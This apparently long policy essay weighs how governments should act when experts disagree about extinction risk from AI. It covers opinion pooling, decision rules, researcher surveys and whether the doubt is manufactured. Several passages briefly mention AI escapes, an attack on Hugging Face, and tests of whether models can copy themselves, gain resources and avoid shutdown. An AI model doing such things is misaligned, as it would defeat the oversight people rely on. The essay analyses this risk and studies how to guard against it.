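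LeCun and Ng argue that the danger is close to zero, and they do not rely on the lack of consensus to make that case. Events such as further escapes could count against the reasons they give. Constantin reported that President Trump said in September 2026 he had no concerns about AI extinction. That is also a claim about the danger, and it needs the same kind of reasons.

A politician who says that nothing needs doing because scientists disagree has made no claim about the danger. The same argument could be made whether the chance of extinction were one in 10 million or one in ten, and no discovery could refute it as long as one prominent sceptic held out. It also leaves out what the sceptics themselves recommend. LeCun wants proper safety standards, and Ng's newsletter recommends that developers test models in isolation and watch them closely.

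Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, came closer to LeCun's actual position when he called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", as Forlini noted. That view implies a role for government, because managers are responsible in practice only if a court or regulator can hold them accountable.

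## The case for hedging while the experts disagree

On 26 September 2024, Yoshua Bengio gave evidence to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee for its study of disinformation, according to the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024). The MP Matthew Green said he had heard people who know the field play down talk of AI growing out of control, and asked Bengio whether such talk was an overstatement. Bengio replied that nobody "has a crystal ball" and that researchers disagree about scenarios ranging from fantastically good to human extinction, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #129 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He said governments should therefore invest to "see through this fog better" and make sure that the catastrophic scenarios do not happen.

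He reasoned the same way about jobs in March 2026, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). He argued that economists disagree about AI's effect on work because they expect it to improve at different rates, so governments should prepare for the possibility that current trends continue.

People who want to gather evidence first would agree with Bengio about the research. The rest of his advice goes further, because it asks a government to act against a danger it cannot confirm. Disagreement among experts justifies that only if the burden of guarding against the catastrophe is also much smaller than the benefit, so the case for acting depends heavily on which precautions he has in mind. The two he recommended to Green that day were transparency and legal liability for AI companies.

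### Why an unlikely disaster can justify precautions

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) stated the general rule behind this advice in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors, for example, keep many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

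Price concludes that the two sides of the AI dispute carry different burdens of proof. A scientist only has to show that the danger is plausible to justify some protection, but has to be nearly certain there is no danger to justify dropping the subject, and must allow for the chance of being wrong.

Price's main example is the Challenger disaster. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the accident put it at about 1 in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. A delay would have done far less harm. But people remember this case because the warning came true, and they rarely hear about launches that went well despite an engineer's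 objections. He also grants that those engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the machines that Hinton and Bengio fear.

Price suggests using the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude limit on acceptable risk. Ng could accept that limit and still oppose a hedge, because his estimate of the chance of extinction is no higher.

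Some people treat the split itself as a warning. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that experts in a mature field do not disagree this much about how a machine will behave. AI developers can train ever more capable systems without understanding how they work inside, so the field's immaturity is not reassuring in the way it usually would be. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the disagreement, but it undermines confident pessimists as much as confident sceptics, and it gives officials no number to plan with.

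### One policy and two experts

Suppose expert A puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and expert B puts it at 0.01%. Hinton has given A's figure for the coming decade, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes a figure just below B's to LeCun. Suppose also that the disaster would cost 1,000 units and that a policy costing 1 unit would remove a fifth of the risk. The policy's expected benefit is then 200 units times the probability of disaster, so it is worth its cost if that probability is above 0.5%. It is worthwhile on A's forecast, which is 20 times that threshold, but not on B's, which is a fiftieth of it.

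The official needs opinion pooling, a rule for combining several people's probabilities into one. The obvious rule is to average them. The two probabilities sum to 10.01%, so their average is about 5%. At that probability the policy is worth about 10 units, so the official should adopt it.

Another common rule is to average the odds geometrically, which means multiplying them and taking the square root. A's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and B's 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999. The square root of 9 times 9,999 is almost exactly 300, so the pooled odds are 1 to 300, or a probability of about 0.33%. The policy is then worth only 0.66 units, so the official should reject it.

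A cautious official might skip the pooling and plan for the worse forecast. At 10%, the policy is worth 20 units.

| Forecast the official uses | Probability | Expected benefit | Policy costing 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 5.0% | 10 | Adopt |
| Geometric average of the odds | 0.33% | 0.66 | Reject |
| The worse forecast (A) | 10% | 20 | Adopt |
| The milder forecast (B) | 0.01% | 0.02 | Reject |

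The experts, the policy and the disaster are the same in every row. Two officials who heard the same testimony could reach opposite decisions because of a calculation that neither mentioned in public.

### Which rule fits this dispute

The simple average is correct if one expert is right, the other is wrong, and the official has no idea which. The policy is then equally likely to be worth 20 units or 0.02, so its expected value is again about 10.

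The geometric rule makes more sense when both experts have weighed everything they know and each has seen evidence that the other has not. An expert who gives odds of 1 to 9,999 is then claiming to have very strong evidence, and a simple average gives that evidence almost no weight. If B's estimate fell to one in a million, the average would still be 5%, while the geometric figure would fall to about 0.03%. On hundreds of forecasting questions whose answers are now known, the geometric rule has been somewhat more accurate.

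Hinton and LeCun are closer to the first case, since they interpret much of the same evidence in incompatible ways. That favours the simple average, though not decisively, because each may be partly right.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio also prefers an average. He would poll experts and average their estimates of the overall risk, each calculated from four probabilities. Each expert would estimate the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI, that somebody would then give it a catastrophic goal, that somebody would let it become autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and that existing defences would hold. An expert who answered 50%, 20%, 25% and 75% would put the chance of a bad goal or misalignment at 40%, and the overall risk at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. Asking about each step separately also shows where experts disagree.

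The choice of rule has mattered in a real estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI and warned that ordinary averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. A critic replied that the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. In the example, either figure would justify a policy that cost 1 unit, but only 9.7% would justify one that cost 10.

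An official who does not trust either rule can instead ask how much weight A would need for the policy to be worth adopting. With a weighted average, about a 5% chance that A is right and B is wrong is enough. The geometric rule requires giving A 56% of the weight, so it favours doing nothing if the official trusts the two equally.

### Planning for the worst

Worst-case rules let the official decide without choosing whom to believe. Under maximin, the best known, the official chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. If A is right, the expected loss is 100 units without the policy and 81 with it, counting its cost, so the official adopts it. Under minimax regret, a less pessimistic rule, the official compares how much would be lost by each mistake. Adopting the policy wastes about 1 unit if B is right, and rejecting it forgoes 19 if A is right, so the official again adopts it.

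The two rules recommend different choices when protection is expensive. If the policy costs 15 units, maximin still favours it, because it is worth 20 under A's forecast. Minimax regret favours rejecting it, because adopting it would waste almost 15 units if B were right, while rejecting it would forgo only 5 if A were right.

Maximin ignores how credible A is, so a crank who said 10% would have the same effect as a Nobel laureate. It is a reasonable rule only for cheap precautions against a forecast that serious people defend.

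### When waiting a year is better

Suppose that instead of deciding today, the official can wait a year for evidence that will show which expert is right, and currently gives each an even chance. If B turns out to be right, waiting saves the cost of the policy, a saving of nearly 1 unit. The expected saving from waiting is therefore about 0.49 units.

Waiting means a year without protection. If A is right, the policy is worth 20 units today but less after that year. Each 1% of the benefit lost to the delay brings an expected loss of 0.1 units, so waiting is better only if the delay loses less than about 5% of the benefit. If the danger is spread evenly over time, the two options break even when it lasts about twenty years. The official should wait if it is spread over fifty years, because a year's delay loses only 2% of the benefit, but should act if it is spread over ten, as Hinton's figure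 for the coming decade suggests, because the loss is then 10%.

The answer would change for a policy that cost 5 units, because waiting might then save much more. Waiting would be the better choice if it gave up less than a quarter of the protection, which would be the case if the danger were spread over more than about four years. This is the reason for buying cheap protection early and leaving expensive restrictions until the evidence is better.

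The calculation makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that the evidence will settle the matter. If there were only a one-in-ten chance of that, and the official would otherwise adopt the policy a year late, waiting would be the better choice only for a danger spread over about 200 years. A government can also adopt a cheap policy now and repeal it if B is proved right. If the policy cost 0.1 units a year for ten years, waiting would then save just 0.1 units, and losing 1% of the protection would cancel out that saving.

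Economists call the ability to postpone a costly commitment a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, notes that waiting counts as a real option only if the right to act later is credible and the possible losses are limited. Neither condition clearly holds for a government facing an extinction risk, because nobody can recall published model weights and no loss could be larger than extinction. The study also considers pilots, which use a small amount of spending to gain knowledge without a full commitment. A government institute that tests models serves much the same purpose.

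Climate policy has faced the question of whether to act now or wait to learn more for decades. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when knowledge grows quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when knowledge grows slowly and tipping points may be near. In realistic models, irreversible damage usually matters more than the benefit of waiting to learn more, which supports acting soon. AI differs from climate because both knowledge and danger may grow quickly.

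*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays the benefits of a technology, from learning by doing, which risks scaling up something dangerous that nobody can later undo. When a government waits to make rules, the companies it might regulate do not wait, so society is learning by doing.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when developers should schedule an extra period of safety research. In the model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard and may lose value as AI advances. Postponing the research is worthwhile only if more capable AI makes it more productive or early findings would have gone out of date, and only if those gains outweigh the risk taken in the meantime. If research is equally productive at every stage and its findings last, doing it first is best.

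### Extreme voices and tiny probabilities

One objection to averaging is that a single alarmist can dominate the result. With two experts, A's 10% keeps the average at 5% or more whatever B says. If eight more experts agreed with B, the average would still be about 1% and the policy would be worth 2 units. It would take twenty experts at 0.01% to lower the average enough that the policy was no longer worthwhile.

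This is a real defect, but the geometric rule has the opposite one. A single expert who answers exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero, however many others are worried, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given that answer. The median, or middle answer, would protect against both kinds of extremist, but the median of two answers is just their average. Officials need forecasts from more than two famous scientists, along with the reasons behind them.

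A second objection is that hedging, like Pascal's wager, lets a huge loss justify precautions however unlikely that loss is. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable but replies that the probabilities scientists claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Bengio gives the same answer in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, and adds that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, because AI could do a great deal of finite harm on the way. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests drawing a line based on how well people can reason about the odds. They do tolerably well with a chance of 1 in 10,000, which is B's forecast, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion.

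Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* also counts a danger only if it is plausible. That threshold might exclude a black hole created by a particle collider but not AI. But the article then applies Pascal's reasoning to every danger that passes, so the threshold does little to limit the problem.

Keeping the loss finite helps only if officials can agree on its size. With a loss of 1,000 units, B's forecast makes the policy worth 0.02. If the loss were 1 million units, perhaps because officials counted future generations, the same forecast would make it worth 20, and the policy would be worth adopting in every row of the table. So people who agree on the probability can still disagree about hedging.

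### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using these forecasts to guide policy at all. They regard the forecasts as guesses, because forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory to work from. Combining forecasts does not correct a bias they all share.

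A forecaster's track record doesn't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who is always exactly right and another who is equally good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. On a standard scoring rule, telling reliably that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts. But whether the example's policy succeeds or fails depends on probabilities in that range. In a 2022 forecasting tournament they discuss, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The policy would be worth 6 units on the first figure and 0.76 on the second. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and few people changed their minds, which suggests that waiting a year won't settle the matter either.

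Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not justify a costly restriction by pointing to an average. They add that a liberal state owes people reasons they can accept before it limits their freedom, for example by restricting open models. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk. Price makes this point about every choice that officials cannot avoid, and Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, observed that the uncertainty counts against inaction as well as action. Englander was still happy to support policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". Whether a policy meets those two conditions is a more useful test for a hedge than any pooled probability.

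### What precaution costs

Precautions can also do harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that countries have a duty to regulate AI, quotes critics who fear that regulation will block "extraordinary benefits". Others accuse the EU of using precaution to protect its own companies. If the policy in the example also delayed medical advances worth 11 units, the total loss would be 12 units, and the simple average would no longer support the policy.

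Bengio answers that finding a cure for cancer a little later is acceptable if it avoids a serious risk that everyone dies. That is persuasive if the risk is near A's figure and the delay is short. But the delay is certain to harm the patients who would die during it, so an official who is closer to B has a good reason to reject it.

A policy might increase the danger, for instance by pushing development to countries with weaker rules. If the policy could raise the risk by a fifth instead of lowering it, its worst result under A's forecast would be a loss of 121 units, compared with 100 for doing nothing, so maximin would no longer favour it. The simple average would still favour the policy unless the chance of its backfiring were above about 45%.

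### Hedges that cost little if the sceptics are right

Liability is a cheap hedge because companies pay mainly when they cause harm. Bengio told the ethics committee that a company that makes it easy for a terrorist to do something terrible should know it will be financially responsible. If LeCun is right that good engineering prevents such events, careful developers will seldom have to pay. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can reduce that risk only through the caution companies learn from smaller accidents.

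Documentation is another example. In the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), Bengio recommended the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 as models for Canada. Both make companies record how they assess and manage risks, which mostly takes staff time. The law professor Michael Geist warned the industry committee in March 2026 that rushed AI laws could do more harm than good, but he also wanted an AI transparency act. His act would cover different things, such as the works used to train models and company policies on reporting users to the police, so he and Bengio agree more on requiring documentation than on what companies should disclose.

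Research on reliable AI would be useful even if AI posed no risk of extinction, because industries where mistakes are dangerous hesitate to use systems they cannot trust, as Bengio told the same committee. He has also called for much stronger security around the most advanced models, which would protect expensive models from theft even if the sceptics are right.

Some of Bengio's wider programme is more burdensome. He told the senators that companies should not be allowed to deploy their systems unless they can give strong scientific assurances that the systems are safe. If LeCun is right, this requirement could keep useful and harmless products off the market because nobody can yet give such assurances. In the example, the loss might then be 15 units instead of 1, and only maximin, of the decision rules considered here, would support the requirement.

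## How many AI researchers stand on each side

Hinton, LeCun and Ng all hold views that are unusual in their field. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad was 5%. Hinton put it above 50% in 2024, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such estimates on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It. LeCun and Ng put it near zero. Most researchers fall in between, but the figures depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked.

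### The 2023 survey

The 5% comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 18,500 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

Each person received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The broadest asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%, and one about humans failing to control advanced AI had a median of 10%.

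All respondents also assigned probabilities to five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance.

These answers are now three years old, and some of the accompanying forecasts have proved inaccurate. The same researchers expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in less than three. As Grace and colleagues warned, knowing how to build AI evidently does not make someone good at predicting it.

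### Why only 3% call it their greatest worry

A larger survey asked researchers who had published AI papers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 replies collected in June and July 2024 and sorted the written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

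Both results can be true. If 1,000 researchers answered both questions in the same proportions as the two samples, about 34 would name existential risk as their greatest worry, and about 410 would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Even if all 34 were among the 410, the other 376 would still worry more about something else. One of them might worry more about AI-written falsehoods distorting the next election because they think that is almost certain to happen.

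The 2023 survey shows the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The 3.4% also somewhat undercounts people whose main worry is losing control to machines. O'Donovan and colleagues put alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. Adding these to the 3.4% gives 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could count in up to three categories.

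Researchers can be optimistic about AI in general and still fear extinction. In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In 2023, 68% thought that machines that outperform people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the American public. Pew asked how people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, so an expert could answer positively while believing that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe.

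### People who did not reply

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers to take their survey and analysed replies from 4.3% of them. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey.

Low response rates matter if worried people are more likely to reply. If 41% of those who answered in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance, but only half that share of the majority who did not reply would have done so, the figure for everyone invited would be about 24%. That is much lower than the published result, but still too many people to call a fringe.

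There is some evidence that people skipped the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

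AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the group that ran it, replies that such cases are probably rare. The invitation did not mention risk, and only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI do not account for that figure. This answers the charge of bias well, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question before.

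### How wording changes the number

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI, but 5% for extinction from AI by any route. These estimates are inconsistent, because the second outcome includes the first. The smaller 2022 survey had produced the same result. Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

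The answer format may matter much more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The lower estimates came from people who first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts this affects the researchers much, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, but nobody can be sure without asking them to answer in the "1 in X" format.

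Survey organisers can also misdescribe what they asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, published a figure of 23% that looked like the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say such progress had happened. Readers pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report.

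Whether experts seem to expect an AI catastrophe soon or to consider one very unlikely also depends heavily on how large a disaster they are asked about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The LEAP experts gave a far lower figure for 2030, between 0.08% and 1%, but they were estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people.

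### Who counts as an expert

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
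| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the events differ, but the choice of experts clearly matters. An official could get a median of 25% or of less than 0.5%, depending on whom they invite.

Each group could plausibly be the right one to survey. Researchers who publish machine-learning papers know the technology, but many of them work on problems unrelated to loss of control. Safety researchers have studied the question most closely, but they chose the subject, often because they were already worried. Their median is therefore weak evidence of what other people would conclude after the same study. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the extinction question gave a median of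 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

Superforecasters have the best record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record on extinction. Experts and superforecasters were much closer together in the newer LEAP panel when forecasting a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, while the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance.

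Staff at the leading AI companies can see models that nobody outside has used, and some have publicly given high estimates of extinction risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A researcher at Anthropic said much the same in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). These statements show that some staff are worried, but not how many. Grace and colleagues found the same 5% median in industry and academia, though "industry" includes far more firms than the few that build frontier models.

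Audiences are the least reliable guide to how AI researchers are divided. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees who answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey gave a median of around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference from the survey's result.

### Two camps or a spread

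The 2023 survey answers look more like a spread with a long tail of high estimates than the two clusters, one near zero and one at some high figure, that would suggest a field divided into two camps. About 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, roughly 48% gave them between 5% and 25%, and 10% gave them 25% or more. Hinton's estimate of 50% would put him in the last group.

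Many individual researchers also have mixed views. In the same survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts across all subjects came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A debate between Hinton and LeCun therefore shows the disagreement in the field but not the uncertainty that experts share.

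*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the public arguments. It describes many separate disagreements, such as whether recent systems are a real advance and whether companies benefit from talk of human extinction. People who agree on one of these questions may disagree on another.

A survey that asks for percentages could still hide a group of firm sceptics. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million and a cautious researcher's 0.4% would probably both appear as zero, although they differ by a factor of 40,000. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) plots the 1,321 answers on a logarithmic scale, which separates small probabilities better but cannot separate answers that respondents rounded to the same number.

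### Whether views moved in 2026

The best evidence of change comes from surveys that question the same people twice. LEAP's panellists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The rise is small, and the ratings don't distinguish good impact from bad.

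Researchers can expect faster progress without becoming more afraid. In 2022, they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they moved that date up to 2047. Yet the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between those years, though campaigners still quote the earlier figure.

LEAP's questions on catastrophe closed on 10 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the Navier–Stokes proof, so the answers don't reflect researchers' reactions to either. Some prominent people have become more alarmed. Chivers reported that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

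In November, a survey of AI researchers found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, 35% had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The evidence suggests that concern grew in 2026, but it doesn't show by how much because the two questions differ. Researchers can also want a slowdown for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

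### A survey that would settle it

A better survey would put the same questions to random samples of machine-learning authors, safety researchers, staff at frontier companies and professional forecasters, and publish each group's results separately. Respondents would estimate the probability of extinction and of disempowerment separately, by fixed dates, and also say what worries them most. Half of each sample would give probabilities as percentages and half in the form "1 in X".

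The organisers could measure how non-response affects the results by paying a random subset of researchers far more than the $50 that respondents received in 2023, as AI Impacts itself suggests. If 60% of the better-paid group replied and their answers matched those of the other respondents, the low response rate would matter much less.

The campaigners at If Anyone Builds It also suggest asking researchers for two probabilities of disaster, one if governments do nothing and another if they impose strict controls. They dislike single P(doom) figures, since someone may give a high number either because disaster seems unavoidable or because governments seem unlikely to prevent it. Asking for both probabilities would separate these reasons and show officials how much difference researchers think policy can make. Repeating the questions every year with the same people would show whether an event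 like the Hugging Face attack changes their minds.

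## Whether the dispute is scientific or amplified by interests

Surveys show how many researchers hold each view but not why, and each side accuses the other of acting out of self-interest. Governments need to know whether these accusations are true. If scientists sincerely interpret the evidence differently, officials can fund research on the disputed points, but if companies are funding the disagreement, calling for more research gives them the delay they want.

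### What each explanation predicts

Manufactured doubt is disagreement that interested parties create or exaggerate to delay regulation. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how it works in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled, although their own scientists had found evidence for it. "Doubt is our product," an executive at one company wrote in 1969. The physicist Frederick Seitz, who had run a research programme for another, later became a prominent doubter of climate science, a field in which he had never worked. On both tobacco and climate, the doubters seldom said what evidence would satisfy them.

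These cases suggest three tests for manufactured doubt. It should be weaker among people with no financial stake, it should depend on a few people or on people from other fields, and it should stay vague, because opponents can refute a specific claim. If the dispute is scientific, people without a stake should disagree too, and their disagreement should trace back to particular premises. Both explanations can be partly right, since a company can amplify a disagreement it did not create.

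The sceptics easily pass the test of numbers and qualifications. LeCun and Ng are experts in the field, and about four in ten researchers in the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. The other two tests require evidence about people's reasons and what they stand to gain or lose.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Fewer than 13 of the 22 were AI scientists, because nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned group included generalist researchers as well as AI safety researchers.

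The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to machines.

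The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The arguments therefore influenced the forecasts even less than the medians suggest.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. The first was that the two groups had not engaged with each other's arguments or did not understand them. This looks unlikely because participants could summarise the opposing case well.

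The second was that they expected different things to happen in the next few years. Organisers and participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts.

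That pair shows why the effect is so small. The sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant would move to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Together they gave the finding a 22% chance, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point.

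An average like this can hide a large change of mind that people consider unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if models showed these abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

Longer-term expectations, the third explanation, accounted for more of the gap. The two groups disagreed largely about when things would go wrong. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, to a set of severe outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction and the loss of half the population.

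The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to reason that several things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought that several things would have to go right for it to survive. The risk is below 1% if four things must all go wrong and each has a 30% chance of doing so, but 34% if four things must all go right and each has a 90% chance. Which way a person frames the problem can therefore matter more than their estimate for any single step.

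The groups also trusted different people. The concerned participants would have been greatly reassured if leading alignment researchers had halved their risk estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their forecasts.

The study has serious limits. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is far wider than the typical gap between two AI researchers. Nobody has shown that people can forecast technology decades ahead. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked whether AIs would kill increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. This was one of the most alarming possibilities for the concerned group when participants had about ten minutes to answer, but when they had an hour, the group's median member said such events would make them less worried.

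The scientists' failure to change their minds is not a sign of bad faith. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The nine superforecasters are the most useful participants for judging whether interests drive the dispute. They were generalists with no obvious AI product or career to protect, and 80 hours of argument did not make them much more worried, which is good evidence that scepticism does not depend on money. The study is weaker evidence about the concerned side, because many of those participants worked on AI safety, a field that would shrink if people stopped worrying. The large survey of machine-learning authors is better evidence there, because most of them do not work on safety and their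 median estimate was still 5%.

### Which premises divide the two sides

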